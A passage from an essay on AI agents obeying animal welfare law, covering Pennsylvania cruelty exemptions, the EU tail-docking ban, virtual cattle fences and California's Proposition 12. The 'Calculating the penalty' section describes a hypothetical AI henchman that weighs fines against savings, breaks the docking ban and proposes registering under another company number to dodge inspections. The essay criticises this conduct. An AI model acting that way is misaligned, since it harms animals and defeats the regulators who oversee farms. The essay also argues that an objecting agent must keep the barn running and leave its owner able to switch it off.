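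The exemption does not cover an untried method, because farmers have not used it year after year. The method is not automatically illegal, but the agent has to apply the ordinary cruelty law, as it would for someone keeping a pet. If the ventilation cut would save $40 a night but leave the pigs struggling to breathe, a manager who understood this and made the cut anyway would be reckless. A new system that gave the pigs more fresh air would be fine.

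The same reasoning puts some limit on the crowding that Coghlan and Parker warn of. If the agent calculated that profits would peak with 15 percent more pigs per pen than any producer now keeps, it could not rely on the exemption and would have to decide whether the extra crowding was bad enough to be cruelty. Pennsylvania's statute is therefore stricter about new practices that make animals suffer than about established ones that may be just as bad.

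### Refusing without abandoning the animals

When the owner orders something cruel, the agent can usually refuse by doing nothing. But in pen 14 the cruel order is to stop feeding, so to refuse, the agent has to keep dispensing feed that the owner has told it not to use. Shutting down in protest would be worse than obeying, because the fans might stop too and 2,000 pigs could suffocate on a hot night.

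A better agent would keep the barn running on its last lawful settings, tell the owner which instruction it will not carry out, and offer to hand over control. The owner could then take over the feeding system and starve the pigs. The agent would not have prevented this, but the owner would have to commit the offence personally. The developer has good reason to let people switch an agent off, even one that is right about the law. An agent should not be able to lock a farmer out of the barn because they disagree about what veterinary care is necessary.

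The agent has to hand over its duties before it stops. A human night worker who objected to the owner's orders could resign, but could not turn off the fans and go home.

The agent may also lack the authority to pay for care. A vet may charge $600 for a visit when the agent can spend only $200 without approval. The statute makes no express exception for a manager whose budget is too small, although a court might find that the duty of care covers only what the manager controls. Farms could largely avoid this problem by approving an emergency veterinary budget in advance. Without one, the agent could keep calling the owner, but the pig would go untreated until the owner approved the visit.

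The statute also requires a person to provide for the basic needs of "each animal", which software that manages averages may fail to do. An agent might report that water consumption in the barn is normal while one broken drinker leaves eight pigs thirsty. The exemption might cover losses that happen on any well-run farm, but probably not a fault that the agent detected and left unrepaired because the average looked normal.

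### Cruelty by purchase order

An agent has no hands, so people it hires or schedules would do most of the work that hurts animals. Pennsylvania's cruelty clause lists direct acts, such as beating an animal. Its clause on cropping dogs' ears also covers anyone who "causes or procures" the act, and its transport clause covers anyone who "causes or allows" an animal to be transported cruelly. An agent that reads the law literally might conclude that ordering someone to beat a pig is legal, because the cruelty clause doesn't mention causing, procuring or allowing an act.

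Criminal law generally treats people who request a crime, or intentionally help with it, as accomplices. A law-following agent should therefore refuse to order someone to beat an animal, just as it would refuse to operate a machine that did the beating. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would be nearly useless in a barn if an agent could avoid the law by hiring a contractor.

Accomplice law works less well when nobody asks for anything cruel. At the Pennsylvania dairy, according to the charity's evidence, workers skipped the anaesthetic to save time and money. Suppose an agent gives one worker three hours to dehorn 60 calves. That leaves three minutes for each calf, too little time to restrain it, inject the anaesthetic, wait for it to work and remove the horns. The agent may have intended only to keep the wage bill low. An accomplice usually has to intend the crime, so a prosecutor might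 struggle to show that a human manager who set the same schedule was an accomplice.

Neglect may be easier to apply. Bowes found that burning off calves' horns without pain relief could count as neglect as well as cruelty, because it denies them necessary medical care. A manager with a duty of care can commit neglect without touching the animal or wanting it to suffer. On this reading, the agent should allow enough time for pain relief, order the drugs, and check that the worker used them.

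The agent also has to act on what it learns. If a contractor kicks a pig without warning, the contractor is responsible. But if the barn's cameras record this on Tuesday and the agent books the same person for Thursday, the agent is taking an obvious risk with the animals. A law-following agent would find someone else and tell the owner why.

Courts rarely deal with these management decisions. The Animal Welfare Institute observes that prosecutions usually punish workers, while the managers who allowed or created the conditions continue as before. The Pennsylvania ruling, however, revived complaints against the company, its owner and a supervisor as well as three workers. An agent that checked its own schedules for foreseeable suffering could prevent harm for which a human manager would probably never be charged.

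### When software sets the custom

The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Customary Cruelty in the Farm Industry* argues that exemptions for customary practices let the industry regulate itself, because farmers make a practice lawful by using it widely. At present, that takes many separate decisions by farmers. If agents from two or three companies ran most barns, one software update could change overnight how millions of animals live.

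Pennsylvania's words "year after year" would delay the legal effect. A method introduced by a recent software update is not yet normal, but it might be after a few years, because farmers would have adopted software that uses it. Bowes refused to judge what is normal by a single farm's habits, but a supplier that served 60 percent of the state's barns could change practice across the industry. A court might then find a practice normal even though only a few engineers had ever considered it.

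The agents could also mislead one another. Each might check whether a method is normal by looking at data from other barns, most of which run the same software, so an early mistake would look like an industry standard. New Jersey's court objected to similar circular reasoning when the Department treated a procedure as humane because a supposedly knowledgeable person had chosen how to do it.

Software could also make the law stricter. If cautious agents stopped booking castration without pain relief, the practice might eventually no longer be normal, and farmers who continued it would lose the exemption. Animals would benefit, but an AI developer would have helped change what counts as a crime without a vote in the legislature.

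As a precaution, agents could rely on industry manuals and veterinary guidance with publication dates, and give little weight to what other agents do. The Pennsylvania court used the manual of the National Dairy FARM Program, whose participants produce 98 percent of US milk, as evidence of accepted practice. The manual is public enough for people to dispute its contents, but a federation of milk producers established the programme and has an interest in what the manual permits.

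Legislatures could reduce this dependence on custom by adding a condition to the exemption, as Vermont did. Vermont's condition that practices "minimize pain and suffering" might be especially demanding for a capable agent. The agent could compare ten ways of housing a cow in an afternoon, which a farmer may never have done, and would then find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably have done more to reduce suffering.

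## The EU ban on routine pig tail docking, a strict rule weakly enforced

Routine docking of pigs' tails has been illegal in the EU since the early 1990s, yet farmers in most member states still dock nearly every pig. In Pennsylvania, a painful practice can become lawful because enough farmers follow it, but widespread docking has not made it lawful in the EU. An AI agent that handles veterinary orders for a farm that routinely docks tails therefore can't follow both the law and the custom.

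### What the rule requires

Docking means cutting or burning off part of a piglet's tail, usually without anaesthetic. Farmers do it because pigs in bare, crowded pens bite one another's tails, which can cause painful wounds.

The EU's current rule is in *Council Directive 2008/120/EC* (2008), which sets minimum standards for keeping pigs. The directive bans any procedure that removes or damages a sensitive part of a pig's body, except for treatment, diagnosis or identification. It also allows a few other exceptions, including "docking of a part of the tail".

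Under the exception, farmers still must not dock tails routinely, and they need evidence that pigs have already suffered injuries, such as bitten ears or tails. Before docking, they must try other ways to prevent biting, taking into account the pigs' surroundings and how many share a pen, and they must change inadequate conditions. Only a vet or a trained and experienced person may dock a tail. After a piglet's seventh day, only a vet may do it, and the vet must use an anaesthetic and prolonged pain relief.

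A farmer should therefore improve the barn, see whether the pigs still injure each other, and dock only if they do. Other parts of the directive indicate that a decent barn gives each 100-kilogram pig kept in a group at least 0.65 square metres of floor, and gives all pigs permanent access to enough straw, hay or similar material to root in. The EU's food safety agency concluded in 2022 that docking "is not necessary if husbandry practices and management are appropriate", according to Compassion in World Farming's *EU legislation on the tail docking of pigs* (2025), a letter from animal charities to the European Commission. If that is right, very few farms should qualify for the exception.

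The directive doesn't specify how many injuries count as evidence, how recent they must be, or how long a farmer must try other measures.

### Docking rates

The Commission stated in 2021 that docking was routine in 26 of 28 member states and affected about 150 million pigs a year. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, says in its commentary *After 30 years of failure, the EU must enforce animal welfare law* (2026) that only Finland and Sweden comply. Since the Commission's count predates Brexit, the United Kingdom must have been one of the 26, and its enforcement was evidently no better than most of the continent's.

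A survey of 24 European countries found that farmers docked the tails of 77 percent of pigs on average, with a median of 95 percent (Veterinary Practice's *Majority of pigs are still tail docked in Europe despite legislation*). CEPS gives the same 77 percent for the EU without Finland and Sweden, but this figure probably comes from the older survey, whose average included both countries. The true rate in the other 25 EU countries is therefore likely to be higher.

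Some national figures are more recent. The Danish figure comes from *Kontrol med grises velfærd* (2026), a report by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, on pig welfare inspections. The Dutch figure comes from *Illegal docking of piglet tails in the Netherlands* (Hazekamp, 2024), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament. A trade press report by IHS Markit describes audits in Germany and Spain.

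| Country | Pigs with docked tails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Sweden | Under 5% | Veterinary Practice |
| Norway and Switzerland (outside the EU) | Under 5% | Veterinary Practice |
| Denmark | 95% | Rigsrevisionen, for 2024 |
| Netherlands | 99% | Hazekamp, for 2024 |
| Germany and Spain | Well over 95% | IHS Markit, for 2018 |
| Italy | 95 to 100% | CEPS, for 2026 |

The directive lets member states adopt stricter rules, and Finland and Sweden both prohibit docking nationally. A flat ban is much easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds docked pigs in Sweden has found a breach, while one in Spain still has to decide whether the farmer first tried hard enough to prevent biting. The same would be true for an AI agent.

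### Thirty years of mild enforcement

In 2012 the Danish Animal Welfare Society complained to the Commission about Denmark. According to CEPS, Denmark was not implementing the law properly, but the Commission declined to start infringement proceedings, through which it can take a member state to court. It relied instead on guidelines and e-learning tools, and it never developed the e-learning tools.

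The Commission issued a recommendation on reducing docking in March 2016 (3tres3, *EC recommends measures to reduce the need to practice tail-docking in pigs*, 2016) and later asked governments for action plans by the end of 2018. According to IHS Markit, only Denmark's plan had adequate criteria for all six risk factors for biting. But a European Commission audit (2018) had already found that an existing Danish plan for pig welfare had not yet improved compliance.

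In January 2025 the Commission agreed to investigate another complaint about Denmark. A month later, Compassion in World Farming and more than 30 other groups asked it to open infringement proceedings.

The Danish audit of April 2026 is the most detailed account of what happens on farms. Denmark has about 3,000 pig producers. The food agency inspects all kinds of producers, and a separate agency inspects the roughly 2,000 that receive EU farm subsidies. Between 2019 and 2024 the food agency made 4,953 visits and recorded 4,407 breaches of pig welfare rules. It responded to 31 percent of the breaches with advice and to 65 percent with its mildest sanction, a formal reminder to obey the rule, and reported about 4 percent to the police.

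The subsidy agency made 518 visits in those years and never cut a subsidy because of tail docking. Rigsrevisionen thinks this is probably because the food agency had told it to check only some of the docking rules. Inspectors were to check that a farmer had a risk assessment and a plan for phasing out docking, but not what either document contained.

Denmark's regulations also weaken the ban. A farmer may routinely dock pigs if the farm receiving them needs docked pigs, even if the same company owns both farms. Poor conditions on the receiving farm can therefore justify docking every pig sent there. In the English extract from its report, *Inspections of pig welfare*, Rigsrevisionen finds it "difficult to see how this practice can comply with EU rules".

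The EU is revising its farm welfare laws. The European Commission adopted a livestock strategy on July 7, 2026, which promises new rules for hens and broiler chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The pig proposal could strengthen or weaken the docking rule, but for now the 2008 directive still applies.

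### An order to dock every piglet

Imagine a Danish company that breeds piglets on one farm and fattens 10,000 of them a year on another. An AI agent books the vet, buys medicines and equipment, schedules procedures and keeps the records. The owner tells it to renew a standing order to dock every piglet's tail at three days old. The fattening barn is crowded, and each pen has two sticks for the pigs to chew.

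The directive is addressed to member states, whose national laws bind farmers, so it does not apply to the agent directly. An agent that treats farmers' duties as its own still has to decide what the law requires here.

An agent that follows the text should not renew the order. The Danish regulation seems to allow it, because the fattening farm "needs" docked pigs, but national courts must interpret national law in line with an EU directive as far as the wording permits. On that reading, the farm needs docked pigs only if it has provided better material and enough space and its pigs have still injured each other. The owner has no evidence of this.

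The agent shouldn't just cancel the docking, though. Putting thousands of pigs with intact tails into an unchanged barn could lead to an outbreak of biting, which would be worse for many of them than docking. The directive requires the farm to improve conditions first. The agent could order straw, tell the owner that the pens are too crowded, and propose raising one batch with intact tails in a better pen. If those pigs still injured each other, the farm would have some of the evidence that the exception requires.

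An agent that relied on the Danish authorities would renew the order. It would write and file a risk assessment and a plan to phase out docking. Under the food agency's guidance, even two sticks are enough for a pen of 10 to 18 pigs.

There is a reasonable case for doing this, since farmers should usually be able to rely on official guidance and few people would want software to overrule a ministry whenever it preferred another interpretation. But officials disagree. EURCAW-Pigs, the EU's reference centre for pig welfare, advises inspectors to compare a farmer's risk assessment with the changes made to the barn. The agent would have to decide whether to follow the Danish authorities or the EU centre, and Denmark's own auditors have criticised the Danish approach. Guidance is useful for filling gaps in the directive, such as how to assess a barn's air quality, but much less so when it allows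 what the directive forbids.

### Calculating the penalty

An AI henchman would consider only the likely punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that docking saves €2 per pig in straw, labour and space. An inspector visits the farm one year in ten and, on one visit in twenty, fines it €5,000 for docking.

- Expected penalty: 0.10 × 0.05 × €5,000 = €25 a year
- Saving: 10,000 × €2 = €20,000 a year

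The henchman would renew the order, because at these odds docking would stay profitable unless the fine exceeded €4 million. The subsidy agency's actual record is even more favourable to the farm, since none of its 518 visits led to a sanction for docking. Even if an inspector came every year and punished every breach, a €5,000 fine would cost the farm only a quarter of what it saved by docking.

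A henchman would also look for ways to reduce the risk. Rigsrevisionen examined 100 company numbers that had pig herds but were not on the subsidy agency's inspection list. In 21 cases, the producer had received subsidies under another company number. Two of these producers had previously lost subsidies for breaking pig welfare rules. By applying under a different number, they could avoid another inspection and the heavier penalty for a repeat offence. The agency introduced checks for this in 2026. An agent that cared only about penalties would have reason to suggest this trick, and to look for another one once the checks began.

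O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI henchmen to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. The bad man wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. He breaks the law if the likely gain exceeds the likely punishment.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, which he called the internal point of view. Someone who takes it uses the law as a standard for guiding and judging conduct. They may think a particular rule is foolish or even wrong, but still accept that it creates an obligation. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people dispute whether an AI can have this attitude, but argue that developers can design an AI to act as if it did.

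For the docking order, the agent should therefore ignore the odds of getting caught. The chance of an inspection depends on things like the agency's budget and how it selects farms, not on whether the pigs have straw or whether docking them is legal.

One of the main benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues expect from their proposal also requires AI agents to ignore the odds of being caught. They argue that if agents reliably follow the law, the state will need to spend less on enforcing it. But if Denmark halved its inspections because farms used law-following agents, and the agents then recalculated the risk, docking would become even more attractive.

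The severity of a penalty can show how seriously lawmakers regard an offence, so a developer might reasonably use it to decide which laws an agent must follow. But the mild penalties in Denmark mostly reflect the agencies' choices. Under the subsidy agency's own guidance, the starting point for a deliberate breach is a cut of 15 to 20 percent, and a farmer can lose the whole subsidy in a serious case. Between 2019 and 2024, about 85 percent of the agency's cuts for welfare breaches were only 1 or 3 percent.

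### When courts rarely hear a case

An AI agent trying to predict how a court would rule on tail docking has very little information to use. By mid-2026, according to CEPS, countries that broke the rule had still faced no consequences, and the Danish police hear about only a small share of breaches.

Pigs cannot bring cases themselves. To sue, a party needs standing, which usually means showing that the breach affects its own rights or interests. A neighbour who objects to docking generally cannot show this, and neither can many charities. Anyone can complain to the Commission, but a complainant cannot force it to take a country to court. Outside the EU, the charity in the Pennsylvania dairy case similarly had to go to court just to challenge the district attorney's refusal to prosecute.

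A recent victory for animal charities illustrates the problem. Nearly 1.4 million people signed an initiative against cages on farms, and the Commission promised a legislative proposal by the end of 2023 but never produced one. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission should have given a new timetable, as The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) reports. The citizens behind the initiative could bring this case because EU rules on such initiatives gave them a right to a proper answer. The court did not decide whether farmers may keep hens in cages.

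An agent that tries to predict a court's decision should ask how a court would rule if someone brought a case about this farm's docking. A court will almost certainly never hear about the docking, but an agent that relies on that is making the bad man's calculation again.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not want an agent to consider that it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon, because none of these makes the conduct legal. They compare this with US federal courts, which sometimes have to guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law. A federal judge may study the state court's earlier decisions, but may not take into account that one of its judges is easy to bribe. An agent should likewise disregard the fact that pigs have nobody to sue on their behalf.

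Asked this way, the question probably has the same answer that the text gives. A court would start with the directive, and it is hard to see how docking 10,000 piglets a year under a standing order would not be routine. Predicting a court's decision is less helpful for details that no court has settled, such as whether bites from two years ago count as evidence. For these, the agent can rely on little except its own reading and whatever guidance exists.

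A law-following agent should treat the ban as law even if the company argues instead that it has lapsed because almost nobody follows it. EU governments cannot cancel a directive by ignoring it, although a few legal systems do let some old laws lapse this way. In Scotland, for example, acts of the pre-1707 parliament can lose their force through long disuse. The docking rule has not been forgotten, either. The Council re-enacted it in 2008, the Commission issued a recommendation on it in 2016, and Finnish and Swedish farmers raise pigs without docking.

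### If the rule were suddenly enforced

The ban on routine tail docking has cost Danish pig farmers almost nothing for thirty years. If every farm used an AI agent that followed the text of the ban, farmers would have to change their barns within months. Legal scholars who write about perfect enforcement worry about this kind of change. The Institute for Law & AI describes law-following AI as a form of automated compliance, which resembles perfect enforcement because the agents comply without anyone having to police them.

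One concern raised at the institute's workshop comes from research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Software that monitored the whole internet for breaches could give practical effect to rules that authorities rarely enforce, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. Another concern is that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support. For example, most drivers want speed limits, but few would want a fine every time they drove slightly too fast.

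It is hard to know whether the governments that adopted the docking rule expected farmers to ignore it. Some may have, and Denmark's exception for farms that "need" docked pigs suggests that its officials were happy for docking to continue. But the directive says that inadequate conditions "must be changed", which suggests that farmers were supposed to change them. Even if lawmakers privately expected a law to fail, that would be a poor reason for an agent to disregard it.

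Another weakness of the comparison with speeding is that drivers, who benefit from some leniency, also bear part of the risk from other people's speeding. With docking, the farmer gets the benefit and the pig loses its tail. Resentment among farmers is a practical problem, but it doesn't show that leniency is fair to the animals.

The strongest objection is that a software update could impose the docking rule overnight, whereas governments usually give farmers years to adapt to rule changes. A leaked Commission plan would give egg producers a 12-year transition and let them keep cages until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Pig farmers have had more than thirty years' notice, but many built barns in that time with their governments' approval, and a sudden change could harm the pigs too.

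Developers could respond by limiting how rigorously an agent follows the law. The workshop report concludes that agents probably should not follow the law perfectly, at least for many laws. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, partly because it is hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts and partly because legal systems may need some disobedience to evolve.

These reasons support only certain kinds of flexibility about docking. An agent could give the owner the benefit of the doubt when the evidence of injuries is debatable. It could also accept a short transition, in which the company improves one part of the fattening barn at a time and stops docking the piglets that will go there. This would be less than the directive requires, but safer for the pigs than an immediate stop in a bad barn. The agent would have to hold the owner to the dates, or docking would continue, as it has under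 Danish plans to phase it out. Preferably, a regulator would set the timetable so that each AI company did not have to invent its own. The agent still could not keep docking because an inspection is unlikely.

### How farms might respond

An owner who dislikes the agent's answer could switch to another AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen, agents willing to break the law for their users, because every legal limit on an agent restricts what it can do for its user. They also suspect that many ordinary people wouldn't mind an agent that committed minor legal violations for them. A pig farmer who could save €20,000 a year might well be one of them. The farmer could also have a worker dock the tails without using AI at all.

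One strict agent would therefore protect few pigs by itself, but it would protect more if farms had a reason to use it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI agents could refuse to deal with other agents that had not been verified as law-following. Farm subsidies would be a good place to try this, because farmers must already obey welfare rules to receive them. A subsidy agency could require any AI system that manages a farm's compliance to pass a test on those rules.

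Some owners would keep the agent and give it false information. An owner could record that 40 pigs had bitten tails last month, and an agent that only handles orders and records could not check. Inspectors might not notice the false entry either. EURCAW-Pigs warns that docked and bitten tails can look alike because both have scarred or misshapen ends, although a pen full of short tails of similar length suggests docking.

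False injury reports may be less of a problem than false claims about prevention, because real injuries are common even on farms that dock. CEPS cites a report by the Danish broadcaster TV2 that a quarter of inspections found untreated bites on docked tails. An owner would more often need to lie about having tried straw and extra space first. If the agent also did the farm's other purchasing, it could check the claim about straw fairly easily, because a farm that claims to give 10,000 pigs fresh straw should be buying or growing a lot of it.

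Farmers could also lobby against the rule, and the pig proposal due by July 2027 gives them an opportunity. If the EU repealed the ban, most pigs would lose little at first because their keepers already ignore it, but charities and auditors would no longer have a law to cite. Governments might instead pay farmers to comply. Denmark already has a €20 million aid package to reduce tail biting. CEPS objects that the package pays farmers to treat a problem they have been illegally hiding by docking. The complaint is fair, but money for straw and space would make it easier for a farm to do what its agent told it the law required.

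## Different laws in different places: virtual fences and pork orders

An AI agent that works in several countries at once must first find out whose animal law to follow, whereas a Danish pig farmer already knows which country's rules apply to the farm, even if nobody enforces them. The question is fairly easy to answer when the agent operates equipment on a farm, because the animals are all in one place, but much harder when the agent buys meat in one state and sells it in several others.

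### Steering cattle by collar

A virtual fence keeps cattle in a field without posts or wire. Each animal wears a GPS collar, and the farmer sets a boundary in a phone app. When a cow reaches the boundary, the collar makes a sound, and if the cow carries on, it gives her an electric pulse. *From curious to convinced* (2026), an article from the New Zealand regional council Environment Canterbury, calls the pulse "mild". The article describes a trial on Banks Peninsula, where steep, rocky ground makes ordinary fences expensive. A farmer there uses the collars to keep cattle out of places that would never have been worth fencing, and to move the herd without entering the field.

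Nobody publishes a full count of the animals involved. According to *AI and Animal Welfare*, Halter manages hundreds of thousands of cattle in New Zealand this way. The country had about 9.6 million cattle in 2023, so the share is probably between 2 and 10 percent. Gippsland Times' *Virtual fencing marks new era* (2026) reports that farmers in Victoria, Australia, are taking up the technology too. The head of eShepherd, a rival system, told a cattle conference that such devices could change livestock farming as much as GPS-guided tractors changed crop farming, according to Nason's *Why the future of virtual fencing isn't really about fences* (2026). That forecast comes from someone selling the technology, but the fences do seem to work. A year-long trial in the United States found compliance rates of 99 percent for sheep and 96 percent for cattle, according to Nason's *Virtual fencing delivers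 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (2026). Those rates measure how well the fence holds animals, not how many pulses each animal received.

On most farms a person still decides where the boundary goes, and the software handles the sounds and pulses. An AI agent could do both. Suppose a company in Auckland sells an agent that plans grazing. The agent runs on servers in Sydney and controls collars on farms in New Zealand, Tasmania, Victoria and Germany. At three in the morning it decides to move all four herds to fresh grass.

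### The same pulse under different laws

New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 contains no provisions on AI, but it forbids people to ill-treat animals, which includes causing unreasonable or unnecessary pain or distress. This can include pain caused by a collar. If a lame cow cannot keep up with a moving boundary, its collar might give it repeated pulses. A farm worker who jabbed a lame cow thirty times with an electric prod would very probably be ill-treating it. Under the fictive approach, the agent should stop moving the boundary and alert the farmer.

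The Act gives less guidance on routine use. It sets no limit on how many pulses a healthy cow may receive in a day, or on how long a cow that fails to learn the system should stay in it. *AI and Animal Welfare*, whose author is an officer of New Zealand's Animal Justice Party, describes how little the government has done to address this. Commercial use began in 2020, and the national advisory committee on animal welfare recommended safeguards in about 2021. Animal advocates petitioned for a parliamentary inquiry in 2024, and the government replied in 2025 that virtual fencing was "not a key area for reconsideration". A law-following agent would therefore have to set its own limits or use the manufacturer's.

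By contrast, two Australian states have relaxed their restrictions. Victoria and New South Wales used to restrict electric collars on livestock under their cruelty laws, but have since changed their rules to let farmers use virtual fences, which Tasmania already allowed. Under the old rules, a law-following agent would have moved the Tasmanian herd and left the Victorian collars switched off, but now it can move both herds.

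The pulse feels the same to a Victorian cow as it did before the rules changed. There is a decent argument for the new rules, since an ordinary electric fence also shocks cattle and gives no warning sound. But governments acted in response to a machine that farmers wanted to buy, and a law-following agent has to accept the new rules whether or not the reasons for them were good. If a welfare rule blocks a profitable system, the system's makers can lobby to change the rule, so they don't need an agent that will break it.

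Germany is stricter. Its Animal Welfare Act forbids devices that apply electric current directly to an animal to make it move, or to considerably restrict its natural behaviour, if they cause more than slight pain, suffering or harm. Other federal or state rules can allow exceptions. In a 2006 case about dog-training collars, the Federal Administrative Court held that the ban depends on what a device can do, however gently an owner uses it. On that reasoning, the agent could not make a powerful cattle collar lawful by choosing its lowest setting. A manufacturer might argue that its collar is too weak to cause more than slight pain at any setting. The agent should leave the German collars off until the local veterinary authority has confirmed that their use is lawful.

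### The cow's location

In all these cases, the relevant law is that of the place where the cattle are. A German inspector would not care that the company is in Auckland or that the servers are in Sydney. The keeper usually lives nearby too, so there is rarely doubt about which authority is in charge.

The agent also has the information it needs to work out which place's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use real-time location data for this, and a virtual fence already collects that data. Some farms lie close to the Murray River, which separates New South Wales from Victoria. If the two states had different rules on collars, the agent could include the state border in its map and switch the pulses off when a cow crossed it.

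Kolt and colleagues leave the location of affected animals off their list of options, but this omission is fairly harmless for virtual fences. The list includes the place where the AI system operates, and an agent that shocks a cow in Germany is most naturally understood as operating in Germany. A developer who took that option to mean the location of the servers would get the wrong answer.

### A sales rule that reaches farms elsewhere

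California's Proposition 12 regulates sales, so an animal's location alone no longer determines which law applies. For pork, the rule concerns breeding sows. Confinement counts as cruel if it prevents an animal from "lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs, or turning around freely", according to *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page that quotes the state's code. A sow must also have at least 24 square feet. A typical gestation crate measures two feet by seven, or 14 square feet, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet from Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy.

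A pork chop usually comes from a young pig that was never kept in a gestation crate. Proposition 12 therefore also covers meat from the immediate offspring of a sow whose confinement broke the rule. An agent buying chops has to find out how the pig's mother was housed, possibly on another company's farm. The rule applies to uncooked cuts such as chops and bacon, but not to the sausage on a frozen pizza.

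Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the farms that must change are outside California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the pork industry mainly argued that one state may not effectively regulate farming in others. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has effects beyond the state's borders. By five votes to four, the Court also upheld the dismissal of the producers' claim that the law burdened trade between states too heavily. A company that chooses to sell pork in California must follow California's rules for that pork, but it can still sell pork from crated sows elsewhere.

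The industry then turned to Congress. In 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying housing standards to meat from other states. The House included nearly the same text in section 12006 of the farm bill it passed at the end of April 2026. Groz (2026) warns in *The Meat Industry's Tireless Effort to Keep Live Pigs in Coffins* that the measure could invalidate scores of state and local standards on meat and dairy.

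The Senate agriculture committee left this override out of its June draft, according to Kansas Press Association's *Senate farm bill draft focuses on farm economy* (2026). Its chairman, John Boozman, was still "highly optimistic" that Congress would pass it within the year, according to Miller's *Daybreak Friday, June 26* (2026). In September, nearly 150 pork producers went to Washington to demand an end to what their president called a "patchwork nightmare", Guza reported in *Pig Farmers from 24 States Press Lawmakers for Prop. 12 Solution* (2026). The charity Humane World for Animals has since announced that the Save Our Bacon Act has been defeated (*Major victory*, 2026). On December 6, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill they had agreed on and asked Congress to advance it by year's end, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text*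 (2026).

An agent buying pork in 2026 could easily have misread these events. The House vote in April, the chairman's optimism and the charity's announcement did not change the law. The agent should apply Proposition 12 until an Act of Congress or a court decision says otherwise. If Congress did pass an override, the agent would have to drop the Californian limit as soon as the override took effect, even though the sows' crates would be the same size as before.

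### One order for four markets

A hypothetical food company headquartered in Texas uses an AI agent that a California firm developed and that runs on servers in Ireland. An employee in Shanghai tells the agent to buy 100 tonnes of pork chops as cheaply as the law allows and to send 25 tonnes each to shops in California, Texas, Germany and mainland China. The cheapest supplier is in Iowa and keeps its sows in gestation crates, which is legal there.

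The four markets treat pork from crated sows differently. California forbids its sale. Texas doesn't restrict it, though the state has a law against cruelty to livestock, with an exception for generally accepted farming practices.

The EU limits the use of crates on its own farms, but its housing rules do not apply to meat imported from outside the EU. Its slaughter rules do, so the meat needs an official statement that the animals were slaughtered to standards at least equivalent to the EU's. The German shops could therefore sell chops from Iowa's crated sows if the slaughterhouse met those standards.

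As of 2026, mainland China has no general law against cruelty to animals. It has a wildlife protection law and rules on laboratory animals, but neither covers how farmers house sows. Hong Kong has a general cruelty law, so an agent that sees only "China" on an order form may not be able to determine which law applies.

The table shows what would happen to the crated pork if the agent followed the law of only one place on the list by Kolt and colleagues. The last row adds the animals' location.

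| Whose law the agent follows | Place in this example | What the agent does with the crated pork |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Unclear | Withholds it from California only if "operates" means each place of delivery |
| Where the servers are | Ireland | Sends it to all four markets |
| The developer's | California | Withholds it from California and sends it to the other three |
| The deployer's | Texas | Sends it to all four markets |
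| The user's | Mainland China | Sends it to all four markets |
| That of the people affected | Shoppers in all four markets, farm workers in Iowa | Withholds it from California |
| That of the animals affected | Iowa | Sends it to all four markets |

In four of the seven rows, the agent makes the company break Californian law, a misdemeanour that can mean a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. In the rows for Texas, mainland China and Iowa, the agent would also have no reason to get the slaughter statement for the German delivery, and German officials could turn the meat away without it.

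Following the developer's law gives the right result for California only because the developer happens to be based there. If the company switched to an agent from a developer in Beijing, its next delivery of crated pork could go to Los Angeles. Proposition 12 forbids only sales within California, so an agent that applies California law accurately would not withhold crated pork from other markets.

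The animals' location worked well as a test for virtual fences, but it gives a bad result for pork orders. The sows are in Iowa, where crates are legal, and the stricter rule comes from California, where people buy the meat. Adding animals to the list of Kolt and colleagues would therefore fix cases like the fences but not cases like the pork orders. The row for people affected does better with pork because it includes the Californian shoppers. But although the sows are the ones in the crates, the agent would protect them only because California's voters decided to.

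The order is difficult because it involves several laws at once, and the agent should not choose just one. Kolt and colleagues also mention relying on established conflict-of-laws principles, the rules courts use when more than one place's law might govern a dispute. These principles often let businesses choose which law governs their contract. But the company could not escape Proposition 12 by writing "Texas law applies" in a contract or in the agent's system prompt, because criminal and regulatory laws usually specify where they apply. Under California's code, a sale takes place where the buyer takes physical possession of the meat, so an agent can follow the rule by reading the delivery address.

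Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine the relevant jurisdiction. Users are the worst choice if they can name any place, because a buyer who wanted cheap pork would name the one with the fewest rules. A developer could instead tell the agent to check whether each statute covers the act in question. The developer would still have to decide how far the agent should go beyond the laws that strictly apply.

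### Following the local law

The most modest policy is to obey every law where, and to the extent that, it applies. For the pork order, the agent would buy 25 tonnes from a supplier that meets California's standard and 75 tonnes of the cheaper crated pork. It would get the slaughter statement for Germany. It would also ask the first supplier for a written certificate, because California gives a defence to sellers who relied on one in good faith.

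This is what a careful human buyer would do, and it respects each legislature's authority over its own territory. However, it requires the agent to know a lot of law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that many tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction, so a good score on American law is little evidence that an agent knows the slaughter rules for German imports. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents regularly updated databases of each place's law, and testing separately whether they can identify which place's law applies. For a pork buyer, this separate test might be the more important one, because an agent that doesn't realize California law applies will not look it up.

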